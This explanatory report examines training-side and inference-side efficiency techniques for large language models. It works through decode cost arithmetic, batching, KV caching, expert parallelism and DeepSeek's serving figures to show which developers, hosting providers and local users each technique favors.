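# Training-side and inference-side efficiency techniques and which AI developers they favor

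## What are training-side and inference-side efficiency, and what does it mean to favor a developer?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training it takes a great deal of computation, and each answer it gives afterward takes some more. Training-side efficiency means reducing the computation needed to train a model. Inference-side efficiency means reducing the computation needed for inference, which is running the model after training. The two kinds of efficiency may not help the same developers.

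### How a language model is made and used

A model is a long list of numbers called parameters, or weights. Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download, has a trillion of them. Text goes in and comes out as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To produce a token, a chip combines the parameters with numbers that represent the text so far, layer after layer, to calculate a probability for each possible next token. Each of these arithmetic operations is a FLOP, and engineers measure the computation a job took by counting FLOPs.

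Training finds a model's parameters. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), written from inside Anthropic, a large developer, describes two main stages of training. During pre-training, the developer has the model predict an enormous body of text and adjusts the parameters to make its predictions less wrong. During reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks, a scoring system grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. In this second stage, the model learns to solve science problems, write code and behave like an assistant.

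According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field with contributions from over a hundred experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Once training ends, the parameters normally stay fixed, and the model handles each request in two phases, prefill and decode. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives the standard account of them. In prefill, the chip processes all the prompt's tokens at once, much as in training. This takes a lot of arithmetic, so prefill is usually compute-bound, meaning that the chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast it runs. In decode, the model produces the answer one token per step, and each step must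 finish before the next can start. Decode is memory-bound, because the chip has to fetch parameters from memory again for each new token but does very little arithmetic with them, so it spends most of its time waiting for data.

The KV cache, a store of intermediate results, connects the two phases. Without it, the model would have to reprocess all the preceding text for every new token. The cache takes up additional memory, which grows with the combined length of the prompt and answer. A busy server can use one reading of the parameters for many users' requests, which a machine with a single user cannot do.

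Training a modern model includes a good deal of inference because of reinforcement learning. The model generates each attempt at a task, or rollout, token by token, just as it would generate text for a customer.

### The two kinds of saving

Training-side efficiency means reaching a given model performance with less training computation, data or time. A well-known example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts its final training run at 2.788 million hours of chip time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 30.84 million hours, roughly eleven times as many, on more powerful chips. These figures exclude the experiments that led up to the final runs, so they understate the total chip time needed to develop each model.

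Inference-side efficiency means generating a given amount of output from a trained model with less computation, memory, time or money. One technique is quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits. A model with 70 billion parameters at the common 16 bits (two bytes) each takes up 140 gigabytes, which is too large for the 128 gigabytes of memory in NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a desktop machine for running AI models. The same model can be converted without retraining to a 4-bit format, which uses about 4.5 bits per parameter including scaling factors. It then needs about 40 gigabytes, leaving plenty of room for the KV cache.

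Training-side and inference-side gains are easy to confuse because their headline numbers look alike. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) compares three popular estimates. The first is that the training computation needed for a fixed performance halves about every eight months, or falls nearly threefold a year. The second is that training efficiency improves about fourfold a year. The third is that "algorithmic efficiency" among open models improves threefold a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware. This third estimate is about the cost of running models, so it doesn't confirm the other two. Byrnes attributes most of the third gain to distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a bigger one. Byrnes disclaims expertise here and the attribution is a proposal, but the distinction between training and running costs holds even if it is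 wrong.

Some design choices affect the efficiency of both training and inference. In a mixture of experts (MoE), each token passes through only a small part of the model. Kimi K2.5, for example, uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token. Ma and Patterson point out that this design lets a developer build a much larger and better model for a modest increase in training cost, but that running the model then requires more memory and more traffic between chips.

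Other designs add work during training but save resources at inference. Gschwind's *AI: It's All About Inference Now* lists several ways of shrinking the KV cache that a developer builds into the architecture before training starts. Huang's *Democratizing LLM Efficiency* (2025) calls such gains "baked in" at pre-training. A hospital that downloads the finished model gets the smaller cache for free, but it is also stuck with any wasteful design the developer chose. The organization that pays for an inference-side saving may therefore not be the one that benefits from it.

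### Four kinds of actor

A *local user* runs a model on their own hardware, usually for one or a few requests at a time. According to *HyPAIC* (Ha, Rhee and colleagues, 2026), a DGX Spark sells for $4,699 and holds at most 227 billion parameters in a 4-bit format. The largest open models are far too large for one machine. Kimi K2.5 needs about 560 gigabytes for its parameters alone, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs about 900. In the paper's simulations, running Kimi K2.5 at an acceptable speed takes eight of these machines, which cost nearly $38,000 in total.

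People accept this for privacy and to save money. Ha and colleagues estimate that the machine and its electricity cost $163 a month over three years, while buying five million tokens a day from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs $1,836 a month. The comparison makes the desktop look better than it is, because the desktop cannot hold a model comparable to Fable 5. The paper also comes from SK hynix, a memory maker, and proposes a machine with a new kind of memory.

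A *smaller developer* trains or adapts models with far less computing power than the leaders. The gap can be wide even among well-funded companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Universities have even less computing power, as do firms that only adapt models released by others.

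A *hosting provider* serves open-weight models that it didn't train to many paying customers. Anyone can download these models, so the provider competes with rivals largely on price and speed, and its business depends almost entirely on the cost of generating each token.

A *frontier developer* trains the most capable models and serves them to a very large number of users. Huang names OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which handle millions of requests a day and employ specialists who work only on tuning their systems. At that volume, even a tiny improvement in speed is worth a lot of money.

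Huang's table has only two columns, one for very large providers and one for small-to-medium ones, which is too coarse to show who gains. A hosting provider may have heavy traffic and no training budget, while a university lab may train models that hardly anybody uses. Some companies also have several roles. DeepSeek, for example, trains models, gives away the weights, and sells access to the models.

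### Three meanings of "favor"

Suppose a published technique makes text cheaper to generate and works better on some setups than others. The figures in this example are invented.

| Actor | Monthly cost before | Cut | Monthly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local user | $160 | 50% | $80 |
| Hosting provider | $1 million | 30% | $300,000 |
| Frontier developer | $100 million | 10% | $10 million |

The technique favors the local user if savings are measured by percentage, and the frontier developer if they are measured in dollars, since the developer saves 125,000 times as much as the local user. "Favor" can also mean improving a company's position relative to its rivals. Suppose the hosting provider and the frontier developer sell answers of similar quality, and the technique lowers the cost of producing a million tokens from a dollar to 70 cents for the provider and 90 cents for the developer.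 The provider can then undercut the developer, even though the developer saved thirty-three times as much in total. In this sense the technique favors the provider, although the developer could change that depending on how it uses the $10 million it saved.

Position is the hardest of these to assess, because a developer can gain in absolute terms and still fall further behind. Suppose a frontier developer has 1,000 units of training computation and a smaller developer has 100. If a new method doubles what each unit achieves for both, they have the equivalent of 2,000 and 200 units, and as Epoch AI remarks, a tenfold gap stays a tenfold gap. If the method triples the value of the larger budget but only doubles that of the smaller one, the smaller developer can train a model that was previously out of its reach, but the gap grows to fifteenfold.

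*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes two effects of greater efficiency: an access effect, which lets more actors train a model of a given quality, and a performance effect, which lets every actor reach a higher quality than before. When people argue about whether efficiency helps smaller developers, each side is often considering only one of these effects.

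None of these measures captures thresholds well. A 72% saving in memory allowed the 70-billion-parameter model above to run on a desktop machine that couldn't run it before. A data center that already had enough memory would save the same percentage, with no such change in what it could run.

### Why people ask

Some of the interest comes from people who want the world to depend less on a few huge systems that nobody understands. An early example is *Cognitive Emulation*, a proposal from the AI safety company Conjecture that predates GPT-5. Conjecture wanted to combine simpler systems whose workings and limits people could understand, rather than gain new abilities by using more computation in black boxes. It withheld most technical detail because it believed most others were racing to build the most general and powerful AI they could.

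That silence seems to reflect a worry that a method for getting more ability out of a small model would probably also work for a company with a thousand times the computing power. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* doubted that secrecy would help much. It argued that the market pressures behind the existing race would apply to the new method too, and raised concerns about what might follow from the mere existence of a model with a new architecture, even without a leak.

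Huang starts from the more practical needs of hospitals, banks and government offices that cannot send their data to an outside company and lack both the hardware and the staff to copy what the largest developers do. Others worry about the spread of dangerous capabilities. GovAI's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* describes a timeline in which, by the time a small company can train a model with some dangerous capability, the largest investor already has a model with a worse one. In that timeline, cheaper training spreads dangerous capabilities but still leaves the leader ahead.

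### Two claims

Two claims come up repeatedly in these discussions. If both were true, a researcher who feared strengthening the largest developers would know which techniques they could publish freely and which to withhold.

The first view is that inference-side savings mainly help one group of developers, though its supporters disagree about which. Huang argues that celebrated methods such as mixture of experts and speculative decoding suit very large providers and become useless overhead elsewhere. (In speculative decoding, a smaller model guesses several tokens and the full model checks them in one pass.) The opposite view is that savings matter most to those with the fewest resources, since a data center can already share its costs among many users.

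The two views can lead to opposite judgments of the same technique. For Huang, a drawback of mixture of experts is that a small installation must keep every expert in memory while most of them sit idle. Ha and colleagues see the idle experts as an opportunity, because a machine with one user reads only the few experts each token needs, whereas a data center handling many requests together reads far more of them. Both may be right, since Huang is talking about how much memory the model occupies, and Ha and colleagues about how much of that memory the chip has to read.

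The second claim is that only training-side gains advance the frontier of what AI can do. It is appealing because training fixes the parameters, and a quantized copy of a model is, at best, about as good as the original. Distillation looks similar. Bengio and colleagues write that it cannot directly advance the state of the art because it needs a stronger model to learn from.

But the same authors report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from techniques applied after pre-training and from extra computation during use, such as letting a model reason at length before it answers. Gschwind calls inference an important driver of model performance and adds that reinforcement learning depends on generating text efficiently. If longer reasoning gives better answers, lowering the cost per token allows more reasoning on the same budget.

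A defender of the claim can answer that a rich developer could already have paid for those extra tokens, so the saving lowered the price of the best result without improving it. That answer works only if money and chips were not limiting the developer. It also depends on whether "frontier" means the best model in existence or the best result that somebody can afford.

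## What does it cost to generate a token, and how does the number of users change it?

The cost of generating a token depends heavily on how many users share each read of the model's parameters. In an idealized example, a token costs almost 300 times as much on a chip serving one user as on the same chip at full load.

### One decode step

*Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) starts with the simplest case: one chip, short prompts, and a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. In each decode step, the chip produces one new token for every request in the batch. It reads the parameters from memory once for the whole batch, then does one multiplication and one addition (2 FLOP) per parameter for each request.

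The chip can fetch some parameters while it computes with others, so the step lasts as long as the slower of the two jobs:

step time = the larger of (p × N ÷ M) and (2 × N × b ÷ C)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of parameters | 70 billion |
| p | Bytes per parameter | 1 (8 bits) |
| M | Memory bandwidth, in bytes per second | 3.35 trillion |
| C | Arithmetic speed, in FLOP per second | about 2,000 trillion |
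| b | Batch size, the number of requests in the step | varies |

The operator pays for the chip during the whole step and gets b tokens out of it:

cost per token = step time × price of the chip per second ÷ b

As long as reading is the slower job, an additional request adds a token without making the step any longer. This stops when the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, which happens when p × N ÷ M equals 2 × N × b ÷ C. N cancels out, leaving the critical batch size:

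b* = p × C ÷ (2 × M)

Below b*, decode is memory-bound, and doubling the number of requests halves the cost per token. Above b*, decode is compute-bound, so each additional request lengthens the step in proportion, which slows every answer without lowering the cost per token. An operator with more than b* requests does better to run a second copy of the model on another chip.

### One user and 295 users

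The values in the table are for a 70-billion-parameter model on an H100, an NVIDIA data-center chip, at Erdil's rental price of $2 an hour. The chip takes 20.9 milliseconds to read the parameters but only 0.07 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one request. The critical batch size is 295, based on the chip's exact specification of 1,979 trillion FLOP per second.

| Users | Step time | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total | Cost per million tokens | Arithmetic capacity in use |
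|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9 ms | 48 | 48 | $11.61 | 0.3% |
| 8 | 20.9 ms | 48 | 383 | $1.45 | 3% |
| 64 | 20.9 ms | 48 | 3,063 | $0.18 | 22% |
| 295 | 20.9 ms | 48 | 14,100 | $0.04 | 100% |
| 590 | 41.7 ms | 24 | 14,100 | $0.04 | 100% |

A single user gets 48 tokens per second at about $12 per million tokens, while more than 99% of the chip's arithmetic capacity is unused. In this idealized case, 294 more users could share the chip without slowing the first one down, and the cost would fall to four cents per million tokens.

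The $2 hourly rate is now on the low side. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) also gives a median advertised price of $3.53 for mid-October. At $2.74, the two costs rise to about $16 and $0.05, but their ratio stays the same.

Measurements on older chips confirm the two regimes. In *Lifecycle-Optimal Tokenization*, Mittal, Gubrani and Kakollu (2026) timed only a language model's final multiplication, which turns the model's internal numbers into a score for each possible next token. On NVIDIA's A100, a batch of one used 82–99% of the memory bandwidth and less than 1% of the arithmetic capacity. The theory predicted that the operation would become compute-bound at a batch of about 183, but the switch came between 256 and 512. On the smaller A10G, the prediction was 117 and the switch came between 128 and 256. The formula therefore gives the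 right scale, but the real threshold may be up to about twice as high.

Mixture-of-experts models need much bigger batches. A large batch makes the chips read nearly all the experts, so the critical batch size grows by the ratio of total to active parameters. Reiner Pope, who heads the chip startup MatX, estimates a critical batch size of two to three thousand requests for DeepSeek's model in a blackboard lecture (Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*). He assumes that one expert in eight is active, but the parameter counts in the same lecture (37 billion active out of about 700 billion) imply a ratio closer to nineteen and a batch of more than 5,000. Either batch size explains why Pope says that serving users one at a time can cost a thousand times as much as serving them together.

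### Why prompts are cheaper than answers

In prefill, the H100 reads the parameters once for all the tokens of a prompt, just as each step of decode reads them once for many users' requests. A prompt of more than about 295 tokens therefore makes the H100 compute-bound, even with only one user. In the example, processing a prompt of 1,024 tokens takes about 72 milliseconds, while writing an answer of the same length takes 21 seconds because the H100 reads the parameters again for each token.

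Developers' price lists fit this pattern. In the Dwarkesh Podcast lecture, Pope recalls that output tokens have typically cost three to five times as much as input tokens, and he takes the gap as a sign that decode is short of memory bandwidth. Erdil estimates a similar ratio from hardware use. For a 16-bit model of this size served at a practical speed, decode uses about 17% of the chip's arithmetic capacity, while prefill probably uses at least half, so input should cost about a third as much as output. OpenAI's prices for GPT-4o had roughly that ratio. Prices are weak evidence about costs because sellers also consider what customers will pay, but companies with close rivals can't set prices very far from their costs.

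### Why real servers don't reach four cents

The simple formula leaves out the KV cache. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and the model fills 70 of them, so 295 users would have room for only about 200 tokens each.

The cache also takes time to read, and users can't share a read because each has a separate cache. Finn, in *How fast can an LLM go?*, puts the cache for a conversation of about 1,500 tokens at 252 megabytes. An H100 takes 75 microseconds to read that much and 71 microseconds to do the arithmetic for the same user's next token. So with conversations of that length or longer, this model stays memory-bound in decode no matter how many users there are.

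Idle time also raises the cost. A chip rented all day but used for only six hours costs four times as much per token as one kept busy all day. Light traffic has a similar effect even while the server is running. Pope compares a server to a train that leaves about every 20 milliseconds, full or not. New requests never wait long, so a provider with few customers can still answer quickly, but it pays for the unused capacity. Software can fill some of that capacity by adding new requests as soon as others finish.

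In published tests, throughput falls well below the theoretical limit. In an August 2024 round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark, NVIDIA reported 11,264 tokens per second for its newer B200 chip on Llama 2 70B, 3.7 times as many as an H100, in a test that lets the operator process requests in whatever order is most efficient. That implies about 3,000 for the H100, or a little over a fifth of the ideal 14,100. Better software has closed some of the gap. The H100's throughput on this benchmark rose by half in a year, according to AIwire (2025). In another set of benchmarks, Finn found that most setups reached 20–50% of their theoretical limits.

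The research firm SemiAnalysis tested an H100 system on a harder job, running Llama 3.3 70B at 8-bit precision with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000.

| Tokens per second, each user | Requests at a time | Tokens per second per chip, prompts included | Cost per million tokens, prompts included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | about 20 | 1,848 | $0.18 |
| 58 | about 16 | 1,171 | $0.28 |
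| 78 | about 8 | 877 | $0.37 |

These figures understate the cost of generating a token, because about eight in every nine of the tokens counted belong to prompts. If the whole cost were assigned to the generated tokens, the cheapest setting would cost about $1.60 per million tokens, or forty times the ideal. The figures also imply an hourly chip cost of only about $1.17. But the comparison with the ideal slightly understates the server's efficiency, because the server also processes eight prompt tokens for every token it generates. Counting both kinds, it processes 13% of the tokens that its arithmetic capacity would allow.

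Newer hardware lowers the whole range of costs. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Llama 3.3 70B* reports that a B200 serves the same model at 50 tokens per second per user for eight cents per million tokens, counting prompt tokens, although it runs the model at 4-bit precision instead of 8-bit.

### Why more chips stop adding speed

To give each user more than 48 tokens per second, a provider can split the model across several chips, so that each chip reads only a share of the parameters. The chips must then combine their partial results before continuing. Erdil counts four of these exchanges per layer, so Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, needs 320 exchanges per token. Each exchange takes at least a few microseconds, even when the messages are tiny, and longer when more chips take part. Erdil approximates the delay per exchange as 2 microseconds × (√(number of chips) − 1).

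Applied to the 8-bit example, the approximation gives these speeds:

| Chips | Reading time per token | Network delay per token | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9 ms | 0 | 48 |
| 4 | 5.2 ms | 0.6 ms | 171 |
| 8 | 2.6 ms | 1.2 ms | 264 |
| 16 | 1.3 ms | 1.9 ms | 310 |
| 32 | 0.7 ms | 3.0 ms | 275 |
| 64 | 0.3 ms | 4.5 ms | 208 |

Past about 16 chips, the added delay exceeds the time saved on reading, and the language model slows down however much the provider spends. At 16 bits per parameter there is more to read, so Erdil's optimum rises to 26 chips, at 234 tokens per second. A fuller version of Erdil's model includes the fixed time it takes to start each operation and assumes that the hardware falls somewhat short of its specifications. These changes lower the estimated top speed of the 8-bit language model to 152 tokens per second, on 24 chips.

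Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*, a short summary of the same work, gives the rule of thumb that a dense model's top speed falls with the square root of its parameter count and rises with the cube root of memory bandwidth. Doubling the bandwidth therefore makes a data center that already spreads its models over many chips only about 26% faster. It doubles the speed for a hobbyist with one chip, because speed on a single chip is bandwidth divided by the size of the model.

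Generating tokens faster also costs more per token. A smaller batch shortens each step because the chips have fewer caches to read and less data to exchange, but fewer users split the cost of that step. The Dwarkesh Podcast lecture opens with the "fast modes" that some companies sell, which deliver tokens 2.5 times as fast for six times the price. Pope attributes this tradeoff mainly to batch size.

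### How well the predictions held up

Erdil compared the model with what companies were charging for open-weight models in 2024. The fastest provider using NVIDIA chips, Fireworks, served Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens per second for 20 cents per million tokens, and Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens per second for 90 cents. Both speeds were within a factor of two of the maximum under the simple version of the model, and both prices appeared to be less than twice the cost of renting the chips.

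The fuller version did worse at first, implying that the leading provider's combination of speed and price for Llama 3 70B was impossible even with the parameters stored at 8 bits. Erdil concluded that the provider must be using speculative decoding or something similar, which can halve the time per token in the model and so removes the conflict. That is plausible, since the technique was well known by then, but Erdil proposed it only after seeing the mismatch. Erdil also acknowledges that providers may have faster networking software than the model assumes.

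The square-root rule has better support. Google's published times for its PaLM models were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Starting from the smallest model's time, the rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the larger two. The bandwidth rule also fits Groq's chips reasonably well. They have up to 24 times the memory bandwidth of an H100 but were generally only two to three times as fast as the best NVIDIA provider. Overall, the model seems reliable to within about a factor of two, which is close enough to judge tenfold or hundredfold differences between users.

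### What idle arithmetic is worth

The same technique can help a local user, whose hardware has plenty of unused computing capacity but little spare memory bandwidth, and harm a server with full batches, which has little unused computing capacity.

A technique that halves the data the chip reads for each token but doubles the arithmetic would lower the cost per token with few users and raise it with many. For one user of the H100 in the example, reading time falls from 20.9 to 10.4 milliseconds. Arithmetic time rises from 0.07 to 0.14 milliseconds, which makes no difference because the chip is still waiting for data. The user gets 96 tokens per second instead of 48, at half the cost per token. With 295 users, reading time falls by the same amount, but the arithmetic now takes 41.7 milliseconds, so each user's speed halves and the cost per token doubles. The technique breaks even at about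 148 users.

A provider that wants the cheapest tokens will run large batches, and it can use spare arithmetic capacity during decode to process other customers' prompts. One that sells fast answers will run smaller batches and leave more of that capacity idle. For the 8-bit Llama 3 70B, Erdil estimates that a sensible compromise is 136 requests on seven chips, which, with speculative decoding, gives each user 107 tokens per second at 27 cents per million tokens. Long conversations also leave arithmetic capacity idle because the chip spends so much time reading caches, so even a server with many customers can leave much of its capacity unused, as a local user does.

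## Which savings need heavy traffic, and who has it?

Servers make tokens cheaper largely by pooling requests. Of the five main techniques for doing this, only reusing work already done on a prompt saves much for someone who sends one request at a time.

### Keeping the batch full

The simplest way to run a batch is to start several requests together and wait for all of them to finish. But answers differ in length. If four requests need 100, 200, 300 and 1,000 tokens, the batch runs for 1,000 steps and could produce 4,000 tokens, but it produces only 1,600, wasting 60% of its capacity.

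Continuous batching rebuilds the batch at every step. When the 100-token answer ends, a waiting request takes its place in the next step, so the batch stays full as long as there is a queue. 雷峰网's *DeepSeek 又一开源重器！深挖 DeepInfer 究竟藏着多少技术狠活？*, a Chinese technical article, describes how this works in DeepInfer, the software DeepSeek uses to serve its V4.1-Flash model. Requests can join or leave between steps, and an ordinary processor prepares the next batch while the AI chip computes the current one. With a single request, rebuilding the batch doesn't help because no other request is waiting to fill the empty places. Preparing the next step early may still help a little, because the chip would otherwise pause after every token.

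A bigger batch also needs memory for more KV caches. The length of an answer isn't known in advance, so a simple server reserves room for the longest answer it allows. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model on an H100, about 10 gigabytes remain for caches, enough for roughly 60,000 tokens. If the server reserves 8,000 tokens for each request, only seven requests fit.

The open-source serving program vLLM popularized a better method, which divides the cache into small blocks, or pages, and gives a request another block only when its last one is full. If conversations average 1,500 tokens, about 39 of them fit into the same 10 gigabytes, and the chip generates about five times as many tokens per second for the same rent. A lone user gains nothing from paging, because one conversation could already fill all 60,000 tokens.

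### Reusing the start of a prompt

Many requests begin with the same text. A chat service puts the same instructions in front of every conversation. A coding agent, which issues commands and reads the results, sends the whole history back to the model at each step. The KV cache for a passage depends only on that passage and the text before it. A server that has kept the cache can therefore load it and start prefill at the first new token.

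The saving is large enough to affect prices. Franzen (2026) reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts...* that DeepSeek charges $0.15 per million input tokens outside peak hours, but $0.003 if the tokens are already in its cache. The discount matters most for agents. In the recordings of real coding sessions used in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*, most of each request comes from the cache.

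Even a single user gets this saving, because people reuse their own text. In *DwarfStar 4*, antirez (2026) describes a program for running DeepSeek's V4 models at home, and notes that the coding agent Claude Code often opens with a prompt of about 25,000 tokens. A Mac Studio that processes around 450 prompt tokens per second needs almost a minute to read that prompt. DwarfStar saves the resulting cache to disk, so later sessions can skip the wait. The home user saves more time than a data center would, since an H100 running the 70-billion-parameter model at full arithmetic speed would process the same prompt in about two seconds.

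A large provider can also share the cache for common instructions among all its customers, but its storage has to grow to match. DeepSeek keeps agent caches for three days and chatbot caches for seven, in a store of over 100 million gigabytes, according to 卜 in *DeepSeek全面开源推理框架*.

### Separate machines for prefill and decode

When the same chips handle both prefill and decode, one customer's long prompt can delay everyone else's answers. *SlimWise* (2026) explains the usual remedy. One group of chips handles prefill, then sends the finished KV cache over the network to another group for decode. The operator can then choose different hardware and settings for each.

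The prefill and decode groups each need their own complete copy of the model and enough work to stay busy. *ExpertPlex* (2026) cites a DeepSeek-V3 installation with 32 chips for prefill and 320 for decode. An operator that expands in units of this size must add hundreds of chips at a time, even if traffic has risen only moderately. With a single request, prefill always ends before decode begins, so there is no interference between them to remove, and one group is always idle.

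A small office could use a reduced version. *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design* (2026) describes a design that splits the work between two chips in one machine, which share a single copy of the model in main memory. It groups answers into batches of around six, which is modest traffic but still more than one person usually creates by chatting.

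### Spreading the experts over many chips

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, and each token uses 37 billion of them. *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) explains that each token passes through eight of the 256 experts in a layer. In a batch of 256 requests, each expert therefore processes only eight tokens on average, so the chips spend most of their time reading expert weights that they barely use.

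Expert parallelism gives each chip a few experts and pools the requests from all the chips. If 64 chips each hold four experts per layer and contribute 256 requests, the pool contains 16,384 requests, and the average expert receives 512 tokens instead of eight. Each chip also reads only four experts per layer instead of 256.

But the chips must then send tokens to the right experts and collect the results at every layer. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report on a large open model, describes expert parallelism as the best way to divide the work at large batch sizes, when communication between chips is the bottleneck. Some experts receive more tokens than others, so an operator may also need to keep extra copies of the busiest ones.

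With one request, at most eight of the 64 chips have expert work to do in a given layer, and the user still waits for the network. Home users who link machines usually divide the model by layers instead, but they have a similar problem. In tests for *DwarfStar*, a DeepSeek model generated 30.6 tokens per second on one MacBook and only 24.7 when split between two. The second MacBook did speed up prefill on long prompts, by up to 1.85 times, because the machines could work on different parts of the prompt at once.

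### What DeepSeek's traffic was worth

In early 2025, DeepSeek published figures for one day of serving V3 and the related model R1. The Decoder and Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* repeat those figures.

| Measure | Value over 24 hours |
|---|---|
| Input tokens | 608 billion, of which 56.3% came from the cache |
| Output tokens | 168 billion |
| Servers in use | 226.75 on average, with eight H800 chips each |
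| Cost, at $2 per chip per hour | $87,072 |
| Speed of each answer | 20–22 tokens per second |
| Throughput of one server | about 73,700 input or 14,800 output tokens per second |

At these speeds, each decode server was writing about 700 answers at once, and the whole service about 90,000. Decode alone cost around 30 cents per million tokens. A lone customer renting the same hardware would have needed two servers, because the model takes up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter and one server holds 640. At 100 tokens per second, a generous assumption for 2025, those two servers would have cost the customer $89 per million tokens, about 300 times the service's decode cost.

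DeepSeek also moved servers to research and training at night, when customer demand was low. A company that only serves models can't do this.

At R1's list prices, the day's tokens would have brought in $562,027, or 545% more than the chips cost. Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins* reports DeepSeek's caveat that actual revenue was "substantially lower", partly because it charged for only some of its services. The cost figures are more useful here than the margin.

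DeepSeek updated its figures in October 2026, when it released part of its inference framework, DeepInfer. One cluster now handles 155 trillion tokens a day, according to Riley (2026), in *DeepSeek open-sources DeepInfer, the inference framework behind its production services*. That is 200 times the 2025 total, but the amount of work has grown much less. 中财网's *DeepSeek开源推理框架 AI降本迈入系统效率时代* (2026), a short item on a Chinese financial news site, says that 96% of input now comes from the cache. If nearly all of the 155 trillion tokens are input, about 6 trillion a day need fresh processing, which would be 23 times the 266 billion in 2025.

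DeepSeek puts its revenue at $38 per chip per hour, even at its lower off-peak prices. The 2025 figures work out to about $13. Like the older margin, the $38 figure is calculated from list prices. *38美元，DeepSeek算了一笔赚钱的账*, an analysis by Tencent's technology news service (腾讯科技), points out that DeepSeek has not fully disclosed the cluster's hardware, its costs or the share of traffic that customers pay for.

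The smallest deployment that DeepSeek describes as efficient has 64 chips for prefill and 64 for decode. A hospital with a few dozen requests at a time could not keep 128 chips busy.

### Huang's case against efficiency at scale

Huang argues more generally that fixed overheads can decide whether a method is worth using at all when the workload is limited. A hospital, for example, has only as many records to process as its patients generate. Computer scientists often ignore these overheads and judge a method by what happens as the workload grows without limit.

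Huang applies this to mixture of experts, speculative decoding, and elaborate systems that search for documents before the model answers. When requests are infrequent, these searches can take nearly half of the response time. All three techniques also need specialists to keep them tuned, so Huang wants benchmarks to measure the cost of expertise and adoption as well as speed.

The argument fits expert parallelism and separate prefill machines well. Huang's claim about mixture-of-experts models is more doubtful. Huang objects that idle experts take up memory, and adds that a dense model of similar active size is often simpler and faster to deploy. Huang cites earlier work for the second point, but a simple calculation shows that it is incomplete.

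### A 671-billion-parameter model on a desktop

Apple's Mac Studio with the M3 Ultra chip came with up to 512 gigabytes of memory, which it can read at 819 gigabytes per second. The table compares DeepSeek-V3 with two hypothetical dense models on this machine, all at 4.5 bits per parameter. The speeds are upper limits, calculated only from the time needed to read the parameters.

| Model | Memory needed | Read for each token | Maximum tokens per second |
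|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 37 billion parameters | 21 GB | 21 GB | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion in total, 37 billion active | 377 GB | 21 GB | 39 |
| Dense, 671 billion parameters | 377 GB | 377 GB | 2 |

Huang is right about memory. DeepSeek-V3 needs 18 times as much memory as the small dense model and is no faster. But the small dense model is a poor substitute if the user wants the best answers the machine can give. antirez, who has used DeepSeek V4 Flash (284 billion parameters, 13 billion active) and built software around it, reports that it knows more than dense models of 27 or 35 billion parameters and runs faster. This is an informal judgment, but it is consistent with the reason developers adopted the design. For somebody who already owns the memory, the fairer comparison is with the large dense model, which would run at only two tokens per second.

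Ha and colleagues' point that a single user reads far fewer experts than a busy server is easy to quantify. If each token picked its eight experts at random, a batch would need to read this many of the 256 in each layer:

| Requests in the batch | Experts read, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 |
| 4 | 31 |
| 16 | 102 |
| 64 | 222 |
| 256 | 256 |

Tests of newer models show how much of the single user's advantage remains in practice. *DwarfStar* lists the following speeds for one request at a time. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active.

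| Model | Machine | Bits per expert parameter | Prompt length | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Flash | MacBook Pro M5 Max, 128 GB | about 2 | short | 34.3 |
| V4 Flash | Mac Studio M3 Ultra, 512 GB | about 4 | short | 35.5 |
| V4 Flash | Mac Studio M3 Ultra, 512 GB | about 4 | 12,018 | 26.6 |
| V4 Flash | DGX Spark, 128 GB | about 2 | 7,047 | 13.8 |
| V4 Pro | Mac Studio M3 Ultra, 512 GB | about 2 | 32,768 | 9.6 |

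On the Mac Studio, the same calculation gives V4 Flash a maximum of 112 tokens per second at 4.5 bits, so the measured 35.5 is about a third of the limit. Part of the shortfall is because DwarfStar keeps everything except the experts at higher precision, so there is more data to read. If DeepSeek-V3 also reached a third of its limit, it would run at about 12 tokens per second. That is usable for conversation, but DeepSeek's customers got 20–22 in 2025. The gap is wider for V4 Pro, which NVIDIA says can exceed 150 tokens per second per user on its GB200 system, a rack of 72 linked chips.

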